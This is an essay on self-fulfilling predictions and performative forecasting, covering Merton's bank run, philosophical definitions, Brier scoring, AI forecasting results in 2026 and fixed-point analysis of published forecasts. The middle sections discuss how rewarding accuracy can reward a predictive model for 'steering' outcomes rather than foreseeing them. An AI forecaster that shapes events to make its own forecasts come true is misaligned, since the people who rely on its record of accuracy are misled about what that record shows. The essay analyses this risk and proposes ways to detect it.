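# Can a predictive model forecast the future without causing it? Self-fulfilling prediction, the invisible hand and AI

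## The question and the terms it needs

A prediction, or forecast, is a statement about an outcome that nobody yet knows, often in the form of a probability. Some forecasts have no effect on the outcome. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, the forecast doesn't change whether it rains. But where an outcome depends on what people do, and people read the forecast, it can become one of the causes of the outcome. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it comes true at least partly because someone made it, and self-defeating if it fails at least partly for that reason. So when a forecaster has a good record, we can ask whether the record is evidence of foresight or whether the forecasts helped to produce the events. This question applies above all to AI systems, which on some tests now forecast about as well as the best people do.

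The best-known example of a self-fulfilling prophecy is a fictional bank run described by the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing and holds much of its money in a form it can pay out quickly. One Wednesday a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues frighten other depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so a false rumour of this kind comes true once enough people believe it. Merton was explicit that the bank had been sound and would have lasted for years without the rumour. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions, and he thought the effect peculiar to human affairs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in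 *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, credits him with coining the term and notes that he applied it mainly to racial discrimination, not to banking.

Suppose the rumour had been a forecast. On Tuesday an analyst publishes a 90% probability that the bank will close within the week, and by Friday it has closed. Her record looks the same as that of a meteorologist who gave a 90% chance of rain and got rain.

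### Public and private predictions

A forecast about the bank, unlike one about the rain, can affect the outcome, but only if it is made public. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of how machine learning handles this problem, traces the distinction between public and private predictions to *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954). If the analyst writes her 90% in a notebook and shows it to no one, she has made the same prediction, but no queue forms.

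A prediction is public, in this sense, when it reaches people or systems able to affect the outcome, whether or not it is published. A rain forecast printed in a newspaper is public with respect to umbrella sales but private with respect to the rain, because readers can't affect the weather. A share price forecast that a hedge fund keeps secret but trades on is public, because it has reached someone who can move the price.

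Economists and computer scientists use the term performativity for a prediction's causal influence on the outcome it predicts, whether it makes that outcome more or less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a video, so it shows the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

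### When a forecast is a cause

A forecast is a cause if an intervention that altered the forecast and nothing else would change what happens. Take the bank as it stood on the Tuesday and imagine two versions of the week, identical except that the analyst publishes in only one. Let q₁ be the probability that the bank fails in the week with the publication, and q₀ the probability that it fails in the week without it. The influence of the forecast is the difference, q₁ − q₀, which is zero for the rain and close to one in Merton's story.

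Merton could say what q₀ was because he had made the bank up. With a real bank, we can't observe the same week both with and without the rumour. Comparing banks that have rumours with banks that don't is a poor substitute, since rumours may be more common about banks that are already weak. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the same problem in an election question. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the American economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The right answer may be yes because an economy already in trouble would help them to win. That answer is a sound conditional forecast, a forecast of one thing given another, but it doesn't show whether a Democratic victory harms the economy.

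Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict, are trying to get around this, according to the same post. They have AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization. An experimenter can load a saved game, change only one thing, and play on as many times as she likes, so she can measure both q₁ and q₀.

We can't reload history like a saved game and rerun it without a particular belief, but we can sometimes make a rough comparison. Merton described white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions, and therefore out of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took strikebreaking work. Merton reported that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions later admitted Black workers. Much else changed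 over those decades, so this is much weaker evidence than a rerun would give, but it does compare the world in which unions acted on the belief with something like the world in which they didn't.

### How to mark a forecaster

A single probability is hard to grade, because a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain may have been right to do so even if the day stays dry. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Good forecasts need calibration, but it is easy to achieve without being informative. In a town where it rains on four days in ten, a forecaster who says 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone plan for a particular day.

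The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, also rewards her for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. If the true chance of rain is 70%, that forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An exaggerated forecast of 90% has a worse expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

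In general, when the true probability is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The term q(1 − q) reflects uncertainty in the event itself. Honesty cannot reduce it, and it is zero only when the outcome is certain. Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule because the forecaster does best by stating her true probability. Another proper rule uses the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. The proof assumes that q stays the same whatever p she announces.

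### AI forecasters in 2026

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people still predicted real-world events better than AI systems did, and projected that the systems would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Its January-to-April tournament was closer than that projection might suggest. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a pooled team of the ten best bots with a pooled team of ten professionals on 99 questions. On a question that resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result does not show which team was better. In the second quarter of 2025 they had averaged −20.03. Very roughly, the bots went from giving the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did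 to giving it 1% less. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on the institute's own benchmark. The human forecasts date from 2024. The institute extrapolates from them and concedes that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection seems fair, and the institute has planned a new round of human forecasts for this autumn.

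On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, and other AIs came second and fifth. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that in July Metaculus's own forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and that a contest with a four-month horizon does not test forecasts that run over years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI firms, likens recent tournament results to exhibition matches. The safest reading seems to be that AIs and human forecasters are roughly equal on short-range questions.

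The spring tournament also kept the bots' forecasts about as private as possible. Each question was open to the bots for an hour and a half, and others could not see their answers. Typical questions were about Tesla's deliveries or the price of petrol, which hidden forecasts do not affect. Because the design excluded influence, these scores mostly measure insight.

Outside tournaments, customers pay for forecasts in order to act on them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British start-up, has clients who use its forecasts in trading decisions, supplies a large American company with scenarios of coming regulation, and has worked for the British government. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and reasoning from three AI firms alongside experts' forecasts. Lower prices will probably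 widen the audience. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, whereas Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes.

Alexander also asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One system gave a probability of 1% and the other 2.2%. His own movement had recently put money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he stayed hopeful because he thought the question lay outside what these systems are good at. The situation is close to that of Merton's bank. If he and the movement's donors had believed the forecasts and given up, the treaty would presumably have become less likely, and the low forecasts would have looked more accurate.

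### The argument in four premises

Examples like these suggest a general argument about prediction. The version below is a reconstruction from work in sociology, economics and machine learning. None of the writers credited with a part of it puts all four premises together.

1. A forecast that people or machines use enters the causes of what it forecasts.
2. Rewarding accuracy rewards influence as well as insight.
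3. This can happen without anyone intending it, as with Adam Smith's invisible hand.
4. A record of accuracy does not show whether insight or influence produced it.

Conclusion: nobody can tell an accurate predictor from a force that shapes outcomes.

Merton concluded from the bank example that, at least in human affairs, a public prediction becomes part of the situation it is about, and so one of the causes of what happens. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already argued in 1928 that this makes sound economic forecasting impossible.

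The claim about rewards comes from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who distinguish two ways for a model to reach a low error. It can fit the world as it is, which they call learning, or change the world to make it easier to predict, which they call steering. The Brier score illustrates the incentive to steer. Suppose a bank has an even chance of failing. If an analyst's forecast has no effect, her best choice is to say 50%, which gives an expected score of 0.25. But if publishing a forecast of 95% would raise the chance of failure to 95%, she could publish it and still be forecasting honestly, and her expected score would fall to about 0.05.

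This can happen without anyone intending it. Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist, used "the invisible hand" to describe a benefit that a merchant brings about while pursuing only his own gain. Applying the term to forecasting is part of the reconstruction. A firm that tests several models in live use and keeps the one with the lowest error will keep a model that influences outcomes as readily as an insightful one, and may not know it has done so.

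The last premise has two sources. Merton observed that the prophet of a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof that he was right all along. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar point mathematically. They call a model stable if it is the best available fit to the data that come in after its release. Those data cannot count against the model, even when a different model, released in its place, would have produced different data and predicted them with less error.

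## Self-fulfilling predictions, merely correct predictions, and plans

The four-premise argument depends on what counts as a self-fulfilling prediction, and philosophers and social scientists have disagreed about this for decades. Some definitions would count almost no forecasts as self-fulfilling, and others would count many.

### From Merton's definition to probabilities

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy narrowly, as an initially "false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes it true. The bank in his example was sound, so the rumour about it fits this definition. If the bank had been weak, with an even chance of failing that week, the rumour would not have been clearly false at the start, and the definition would not settle whether it was a self-fulfilling prophecy. The definition is also hard to apply to a forecast given as a probability.

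The philosopher Roger Buck proposed a stricter account in *Reflexive Predictions* (1963). He called a prediction reflexive if it affects its own truth in either direction. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, sets out Buck's four conditions:

1. The prediction would have had the opposite truth value if its status, public or private, had been different.
2. Its actual status was causally necessary for the people involved to hold beliefs that affected the outcome.
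3. People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
4. Something about its publication or the consequences was abnormal, or at least came as a surprise to the forecaster or to those discussing the case.

Buck's example was a forecast that defeats itself. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers believe him and switch their land to other uses, so the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little.

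George Romanos replied in 1973 with a much simpler definition, on which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, reads "causal factor" as a sufficient condition and finds two faults with the definition. First, the event might have happened without the prediction, in which case he thinks the prediction did not fulfil itself. Second, hardly anything in social life is sufficient for anything else, because chance nearly always plays some part.

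Kopec illustrates the second fault with an election. Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten tosses favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Jones now leads by nine, and Smith can win only if all ten tosses favour him. The announcement raised Jones's chance from about 0.1% to about 99.9% but did not guarantee his victory, so it would not count as self-fulfilling under a definition that includes only predictions sufficient to make themselves true.

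Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the event at all. This change is the difference q₁ − q₀ from the bank example, and it can be large or small. In the election it is about 0.998. He seems right that a raised probability is enough. Even Merton's bank run did not make failure certain, since another bank might have lent the Last National the cash it needed.

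King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that comes true because of how people or machines use it. The prediction need not start out false, and nobody need publish it.

### Belief, use and mere publication

Unlike Romanos, Buck required that people believe the prediction. Harel agrees with Buck and offers two odd cases in support. In one, a scientist publishes a prediction of how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. The prediction would have been too high if it had not been published. But editors expect it to interest their readers, so they report it without forming a view on whether it is correct, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. In the other, a scholar predicts how many papers a group of journals will publish and puts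 the prediction in one of those journals, which adds the one paper that was missing.

Under Romanos's definition, both predictions are self-fulfilling. Harel thinks the definition is too broad, because nobody reacted to the content of the predictions. He requires that people, or other agents, come to believe the prediction and that this belief explains what they do.

That may be too strict for automated systems. King and Mertens give the example of a website that shows an advertisement because a model predicts that the customer will be interested. They also discuss credit scores, where a low score can raise the interest a borrower pays and so make her more likely to default. Harel allows that an advanced AI system could be an agent with beliefs, but a simple program that sets interest rates can push a borrower towards default whether or not it believes anything.

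Asking what would have happened if the forecast had been different helps to sort these cases. If the scientist had predicted twice as many newspaper reports, the editors would presumably have reported that prediction too, and the scholar's paper would have added one to the total whatever number it contained. But if the credit model had given the borrower a better score, she would have paid less interest. Comparing two different published forecasts is therefore often more informative than comparing a published forecast with none.

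### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

Suppose a teacher hears that a pupil will do well and gives her harder exercises, which motivate her to succeed. If the pupil would otherwise have failed, King and Mertens call the prediction transformative. If she would have found other motivation and succeeded anyway, they call it operative and still count it as self-fulfilling. They compare it to a careless bonfire, which is still the cause of a forest fire even if lightning would have started a similar one shortly afterwards.

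They contrast both with a prediction that merely secures its outcome. A teacher who expects a pupil to succeed may be ready to mark her essay generously. But if the essay is excellent and earns its high mark on merit, the teacher's bias doesn't affect the mark. The prediction would have ensured her success if necessary, but it didn't cause it.

Kopec would not call the operative prediction self-fulfilling, and q₁ − q₀ is zero for it too. The disagreement is partly about what one wants to know. Someone assigning responsibility for the forest fire cares about the bonfire, while someone judging a forecaster's skill mostly wants to know whether she would have been right without any influence, and can use q₁ − q₀ to find out.

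Harel tries to avoid questions about what would have happened, on the grounds that scientists cannot observe it. Instead, he compares a theory's predictions of the same variable at two times. He calls the theory self-fulfilling if the earlier prediction was false, the later one was true, and people's belief in the later one led them to act in a way that was sufficient to make it true. This comparison is useful evidence, but it does not remove the difficulty. Other things may have changed between the two dates, and showing that people's reaction was sufficient still requires working out what it caused.

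The hardest case comes from intensive care, where doctors test a patient in a coma and predict a poor outcome, meaning death or a severe disorder of consciousness. Because of this prognosis they withdraw life support, and the patient dies. King and Mertens count the prognosis as self-fulfilling even though nobody wanted a poor outcome as such and everyone understood how the prognosis would be used. Under Merton's definition, the answer depends on whether the patient would otherwise have recovered, which nobody can now know. The prognosis would probably not meet Buck's fourth condition, because its consequences were neither abnormal nor surprising. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* would also exclude it, because its definition, according to King and Mertens, requires a misunderstanding of the causal process. Excluding it seems wrong, because the prognosis caused the death by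 leading the doctors to withdraw life support, however well they understood this.

Suppose 100 such patients all die, and 90 of them would have had a poor outcome even with continued treatment. The prognosis was operative for those 90 and transformative for the other ten. The doctors' record contains 100 correct predictions, and nobody can identify the ten patients whose outcome the prognosis changed.

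### When a forecast contributes one tenth of the effect

In the invented ward, one tenth of the poor outcomes would not have happened without the prognosis. That is enough for a weakly self-fulfilling prediction by Kopec's standard, with q₁ − q₀ equal to 0.1. But a forecast can also contribute a tenth of the effect in another sense. Suppose depositors would have withdrawn $9 million from a bank anyway, and a forecast of failure leads others to withdraw $1 million more. The forecast causes a tenth of the withdrawals however much the bank can pay out. If the bank can pay out $9.5 million, it fails because of the forecast, but if it can pay out only $8 million, it would have failed anyway. The change in probability is therefore a better measure of a forecast's influence on a yes-or-no event than the forecast's share of the causes.

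Forecasts of quantities raise a further problem, because people's reactions can bring the world closer to a forecast without making it come true. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, takes his example from experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in 1981. Participants received resources that they could keep or contribute to a shared good. A strong version of economic theory predicted that nobody would contribute. Most groups contributed between 40% and 60% on average, but economics graduate students contributed only about 20%.

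Many social scientists regard this as a clear case of a self-fulfilling theory. In Lowe's simplified version, only some participants hear the prediction of zero, and they give 20% while the rest give 50%. Kopec's measure barely registers the effect, because the chance that everybody gives exactly nothing is tiny with or without the prediction. Lowe proposes measuring how much better the theory fits the behaviour it describes.

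The actual experiments are weaker evidence than the simplified version. Later studies disagree about whether economics makes students more selfish or attracts students who already are. It also seems unnatural to call a prediction of zero self-fulfilling when people gave 20%. But Lowe's point matters for the claim that rewarding accuracy rewards influence, because influence can improve a forecaster's score without making her forecast true. With contributions written as fractions, a forecast of zero has a squared error of 0.25 if people give half and 0.04 if they give a fifth.

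A fairly broad definition fits these cases best. A prediction is self-fulfilling when people or machines use its content and that use helps bring about the predicted outcome. A merely correct prediction comes true without that help.

### Warnings and other predictions that defeat themselves

Whether a self-defeating prediction counts as a failure depends on what the forecaster wanted. The growers spoiled the wheat price forecast of Buck's agricultural economist, which was a failure if he wanted to be right but a success if he wanted to prevent a glut. An engineer who tells a council that its bridge will fall within a year presumably hopes to be wrong. Her warning has an unstated condition, that nobody repairs the bridge, so it is still correct if the council repairs the bridge and it stands. It would be a mistake to score her as though she had given a high probability that the bridge would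 fall whatever the council did.

An attempt to prevent an outcome can also produce it. Lowe recalls the story of Oedipus, whose efforts to escape the oracle's prophecy led him to kill his father. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event "the Oedipus effect", whether the prediction helps to cause the event or to prevent it.

Whether a prediction fulfils or defeats itself can depend on how people measure the outcome. Several American police departments have used software to predict where crime will be high, and have sent extra patrols there. King and Mertens point out that if the department counts crime by arrests and police reports, the extra officers may record offences they would otherwise have missed, and the prediction fulfils itself. If someone measures crime independently of the patrols, and offenders move elsewhere when they see the police, the same prediction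 defeats itself.

### Goodhart, Hacking and Soros

Three well-known ideas overlap with this one. The first, Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. This can happen without a forecast. For example, a hospital ordered to shorten its waiting list may stop adding names, so the list shrinks while patients wait as long as before.

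The philosopher Ian Hacking's looping effects begin when scientists classify people. As Harel explains, people accept or resist their category, and their reaction changes the category the scientists were trying to study.

The investor George Soros uses "reflexivity" to mean that the state of a market and the beliefs of the people in it affect each other. For example, banks that think land is valuable lend against it, the loans push up its price, and the higher price appears to confirm their view. A published forecast can start such a loop, but people's mood can also start one without any forecast.

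### Two ways to expect the same thing

The doctors in the life-support case make a prediction and then a decision. In *Prediction and Decision*, the philosopher Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes the two by the reasons behind them. A player may predict that she will lose a match because her opponent is better, or decide to lose it, perhaps because someone has bribed her. Either way, she expects to lose. To predict whether she will lose, she relies on evidence, and anybody else could ask the same question about her. But only she can settle whether to lose, and she decides that based on whatever she thinks counts in favour of losing.

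The same person can predict an outcome and make a decision that helps to bring it about. Hieronymi imagines a player who predicts that she will lose a match anyway, so she throws it to save her strength. Her prediction is self-fulfilling because it helps to bring about the loss. It is still a prediction, since she bases it on evidence about her opponent, and her wish to save her strength is a separate reason for the decision. The doctors are in a similar position, because they base their prognosis on neurological tests and then decide according to the patient's interests.

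Hieronymi also separates an outcome that is certain from one that is impervious to a person's efforts. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a terminal illness that nothing she does can alter. The outcome is uncertain, but all she can do is plan around it. Someone else may be certain that she will marry her partner, even though the outcome depends entirely on her, because she is certain how she will decide. People who give up after reading a discouraging forecast may be confusing certainty with imperviousness. For example, a 1% probability in the AI forecasts of a treaty between the United States and China could already take into account everything the forecaster expects campaigners to do. If so, it does not show that their work makes no difference.

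People can sensibly let predictions about themselves affect their decisions. A professor who knows that he procrastinates has a reason to decline a review he would never finish. White (2020) argues in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* that imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves this way, and rejects the objection that doing so evades responsibility for what they freely choose.

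### The shopper and the detective

An example in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests another way to draw the distinction. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. By the end the two lists may be identical. But suppose the man buys margarine. If his own list says "butter", he bought the wrong thing, and he can't fix that by changing the list. If the detective's list says "butter", the list is wrong and the detective should correct it.

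Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list has to fit the world, whereas the shopper has to make his basket fit his list. A forecast is like a detective's list written in advance, and a plan is like the shopper's.

King and Mertens use direction of fit to argue that a group cannot knowingly fulfil its own prediction. If all the depositors tried to close the bank by agreeing to say it would close by Friday, they would be plotting rather than forecasting. One person can deliberately set off a self-fulfilling prophecy, but King and Mertens think this works only while others take it for an ordinary prediction.

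David Velleman's work complicates this. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) he argued that an intention is a kind of belief, an expectation that comes true because the person holds it. People want to understand what they are doing, he thought, so a woman who expects to walk to the shop has a motive to walk there, since otherwise her behaviour would puzzle her. But not every self-fulfilling expectation is an intention, since a man may lie awake because he expects to, without intending it. Velleman therefore added that an intention arises from a desire for its own fulfilment, and that the person understands that it does. If he is right, someone can sincerely believe something while knowing that her belief is making it true.

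Hieronymi holds that predicting never amounts to deciding. In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will get you to go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk. But the prediction does not make you walk, and to walk intentionally you still have to decide to. Velleman could reply that your expectation was never an intention in his sense, because it rests on trust in the scientists, not on a desire to make it true. The example still seems to show that you can be sure you will do something without intending to do it.

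Anscombe's contrast still holds even if intentions are beliefs. When the woman in Velleman's account finds herself walking away from the shop, she can either turn round or stop expecting to arrive. If she intended to go and hasn't changed her mind, she will turn round.

### Active inference

A theory in neuroscience called active inference comes closer to erasing the distinction. Its main proponent, Karl Friston, holds that the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and the body, and works to reduce the gap between prediction and signal. His full theory uses a more general quantity called free energy, but in a simple case the error is

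E = (s − p)²

where s is the signal and p is the predicted signal. This has the same form as the Brier score. The brain can lower E by moving p towards s, which is perception, or by moving the body so that s comes closer to p, which is action. If p is 4 and s is 10, the error is 36, and it falls to zero whether p rises to 10 or s falls to 4. The final value of E does not show which happened.

According to the theory, the brain raises an arm by predicting the signals that a raised arm would send. It briefly gives less weight to the actual signals from the muscles and joints, which still indicate a lowered arm, because otherwise it would correct the prediction. Reflexes then move the arm until the signals match the prediction. The intention to raise the arm is thus a self-fulfilling prediction, much as Velleman supposed, although he was describing conscious beliefs and Friston's predictions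 are mostly unconscious.

Pessimistic expectations are hard for this theory to explain. A man who expects to drink too much at a party may take less cash and ask his friends to keep an eye on him. If his expectation worked like the prediction that raises an arm, it should make him drink too much. The ordinary explanation is that he believes he will drink too much and wants not to. A defender of active inference could say that he also has a deeper and stronger expectation of staying well, which overrides the first. But the defender must then distinguish expectations that the brain acts to fulfil from those it acts to prevent, and that looks very like the old distinction between desire and belief.

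Direction of fit still applies in active inference. The theory suggests that one mechanism can work in both directions, and that the weight given to incoming evidence helps determine which.

### A test for telling forecasts from plans

Anscombe's example suggests a practical test, which is to see what a system changes when its forecast doesn't match what happens. Suppose the analyst has published a 90% probability that the bank will fail, but on Wednesday the government promises to cover every deposit and the queues disperse. She will cut her probability if she was forecasting, but if she was using the forecast as a plan, she may leave it at 90% and look for another way to frighten depositors.

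The test needs a disagreement, but King and Mertens observe that a self-fulfilling forecast may not produce one. Someone may have to create it, as the government unintentionally did here. With an AI system, an experimenter could do this in a simulation such as the Freeciv games by changing the world so that a forecast is about to fail, then watching whether the system revises its probability or acts to make the forecast come true.

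Many systems will do some of each. A central bank that forecasts 2% inflation and sees prices rising faster will probably both revise its forecast and raise interest rates. The test then shows how much of each a system does, which is still informative.

A bigger limitation is that the test's answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Crime-prediction software may revise its forecasts whenever they differ from the recorded figures, just as the detective corrects his list. The police department runs the patrols that alter those figures, and neither the software nor the officers need be trying to make the forecast come true. By this test the software is a forecaster, even though its forecasts influence the number of recorded crimes.

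Direction of fit therefore distinguishes forecasts from plans, but not forecasts that influence events from those that do not. To tell whether a forecast influences events, one has to estimate q₁ and q₀, or compare what happens under different published forecasts. The conclusion of the four-premise argument confuses these two distinctions when it contrasts an accurate predictor with a force that shapes outcomes. Merton's depositors correctly predicted that the bank would fail, and together they caused the failure. They were predicting rather than planning, since each would have gone home on learning that the bank was safe.

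## Whether a published forecast can be correct

Twenty years before Merton described a prediction that makes itself true, Morgenstern had concluded that a public economic forecast would make itself false.

He argued this in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting"), which he wrote during a stay at Harvard and published in Austria in 1928, when many economists hoped that new statistical methods would let them predict the course of the economy. Some of his objections had nothing to do with a forecast's influence on events. *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), an extract from Robert Leonard's history of game theory, reports his complaint that economic samples were too small and too mixed to support statistical conclusions. Leonard adds that Morgenstern made several different arguments against forecasting and contradicted himself.

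Morgenstern's best-known argument is that people react to forecasts. If a forecaster with authority and a wide audience announces a slump, businesses respond, and their responses change the economy she described. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Morgenstern held that this necessarily invalidates economic forecasts, and that predictions about social life in general face the same problem.

If the forecaster allows for people's reaction to her forecast, they will react to the corrected forecast, and she will have to correct it again. Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Moriarty means to catch him at Dover, Holmes should get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end.

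### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1954 two papers offered a way out of this regress. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the one who is behind. All three asked whether there is a forecast that already equals the outcome it produces, so that it need not be corrected again and again.

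A response function, R, gives the outcome for each forecast that might be published. For a yes-or-no event, R(p) is the probability that the event happens once the forecaster has published the probability p. A published forecast is correct if R(p) = p, and mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point always exists if R is continuous, which means that R(p) has no sudden jumps as p changes. The proof for a single probability is short. Let

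d(p) = R(p) − p

be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. At p = 0, d is R(0), which can't be negative because it is a probability. At p = 1, d is R(1) − 1, which can't be positive. So d starts at or above zero and ends at or below it. Since d is also continuous, the intermediate value theorem implies that it equals zero somewhere between, and there R(p) = p.

The same argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast along the bottom, the outcome up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. A line showing the outcome that follows each forecast must touch the diagonal if it runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break and stays inside the square. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

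Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. They thought that if an economist can work out what would happen without an announcement, the announcement adds no further obstacle in principle.

### One correct forecast, three, or none

Suppose the analyst's forecasts affect the bank according to

R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

and that if she publishes nothing, depositors suspect nothing and the bank fails with probability 20%. Her private forecast is therefore 20%. If she publishes it, she frightens some depositors, and the chance of failure rises to 32%. If she publishes 32% instead, the chance is 39.2%. This is Morgenstern's regress, but each correction leaves an error only 0.6 times as large as the one before, so the forecasts close in on 50%. She could also get there in one step by solving p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which has 0.5 as its only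 solution. A published forecast of 50% is exactly right, and it has raised the chance of failure by 30 percentage points.

Other responses have more than one fixed point. Suppose depositors mostly ignore a faint warning and mostly panic at a strong one, so that

R(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 are all correct. The bank is certain to survive if the analyst publishes 0% and certain to fail if she publishes 100%. Either forecast gets a perfect Brier score of zero, and the bank's books are the same in both cases. She cannot work out which forecast is right, however well she understands the bank and its depositors, because her choice helps determine the outcome.

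The forecast of 50% is also correct, but unstable. If she publishes 51%, the chance of failure is about 51.5%, and if she keeps correcting her forecast to match, both rise towards 100%. If she starts at 49%, both fall towards zero.

There may also be no correct forecast. Suppose the bank is certain to fail without a rescue, and a regulator rescues it whenever the analyst puts the chance of failure above 50%. Then the chance of failure, R(p), is 1 if p is at most 0.5, and 0 if p is higher. Any forecast up to 50% is too low because the bank fails, and any higher forecast is too high because the regulator rescues it. The theorem doesn't apply because R jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.5. The analyst's best possible Brier score is 0.25, which she gets by publishing exactly 50%, in which case the bank fails.

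People who act on predictions often use a cut-off. School counsellors, for example, often decide which pupils need extra attention by checking whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Elections have milder jumps, because a candidate's share can only change by whole votes. But if voters change sides one at a time, a forecast can still come within about a vote of the result.

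In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

### What the forecaster would have to know

Even where a correct forecast exists, it may be practically impossible to find. Suppose the regulator is less rigid, and the chance of a rescue rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 49% to certainty at 51%. The response is now continuous, and 50% is a fixed point. But if the analyst publishes 50.5%, the chance of failure is only 25%, so missing the fixed point by half a point moves the outcome 25 points away from it.

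To find the fixed point, the forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes this objection to Grunberg and Modigliani, whose model has a different correct forecast for each degree of belief. In the example where R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, suppose depositors give the forecast only half the weight she expected. The response becomes 0.2 + 0.3p, and the correct forecast falls from 50% to about 29%. If she still publishes 50%, the chance of failure is 35%.

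Mistakes of this kind can last. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 study by Rothschild of a market in which growers decide how much to plant based on the price they expect. In Rothschild's model, if the public forecast was perfect and the market met certain stability conditions, the price swung by smaller and smaller amounts until it settled. If the forecast was imperfect, the price never reached equilibrium.

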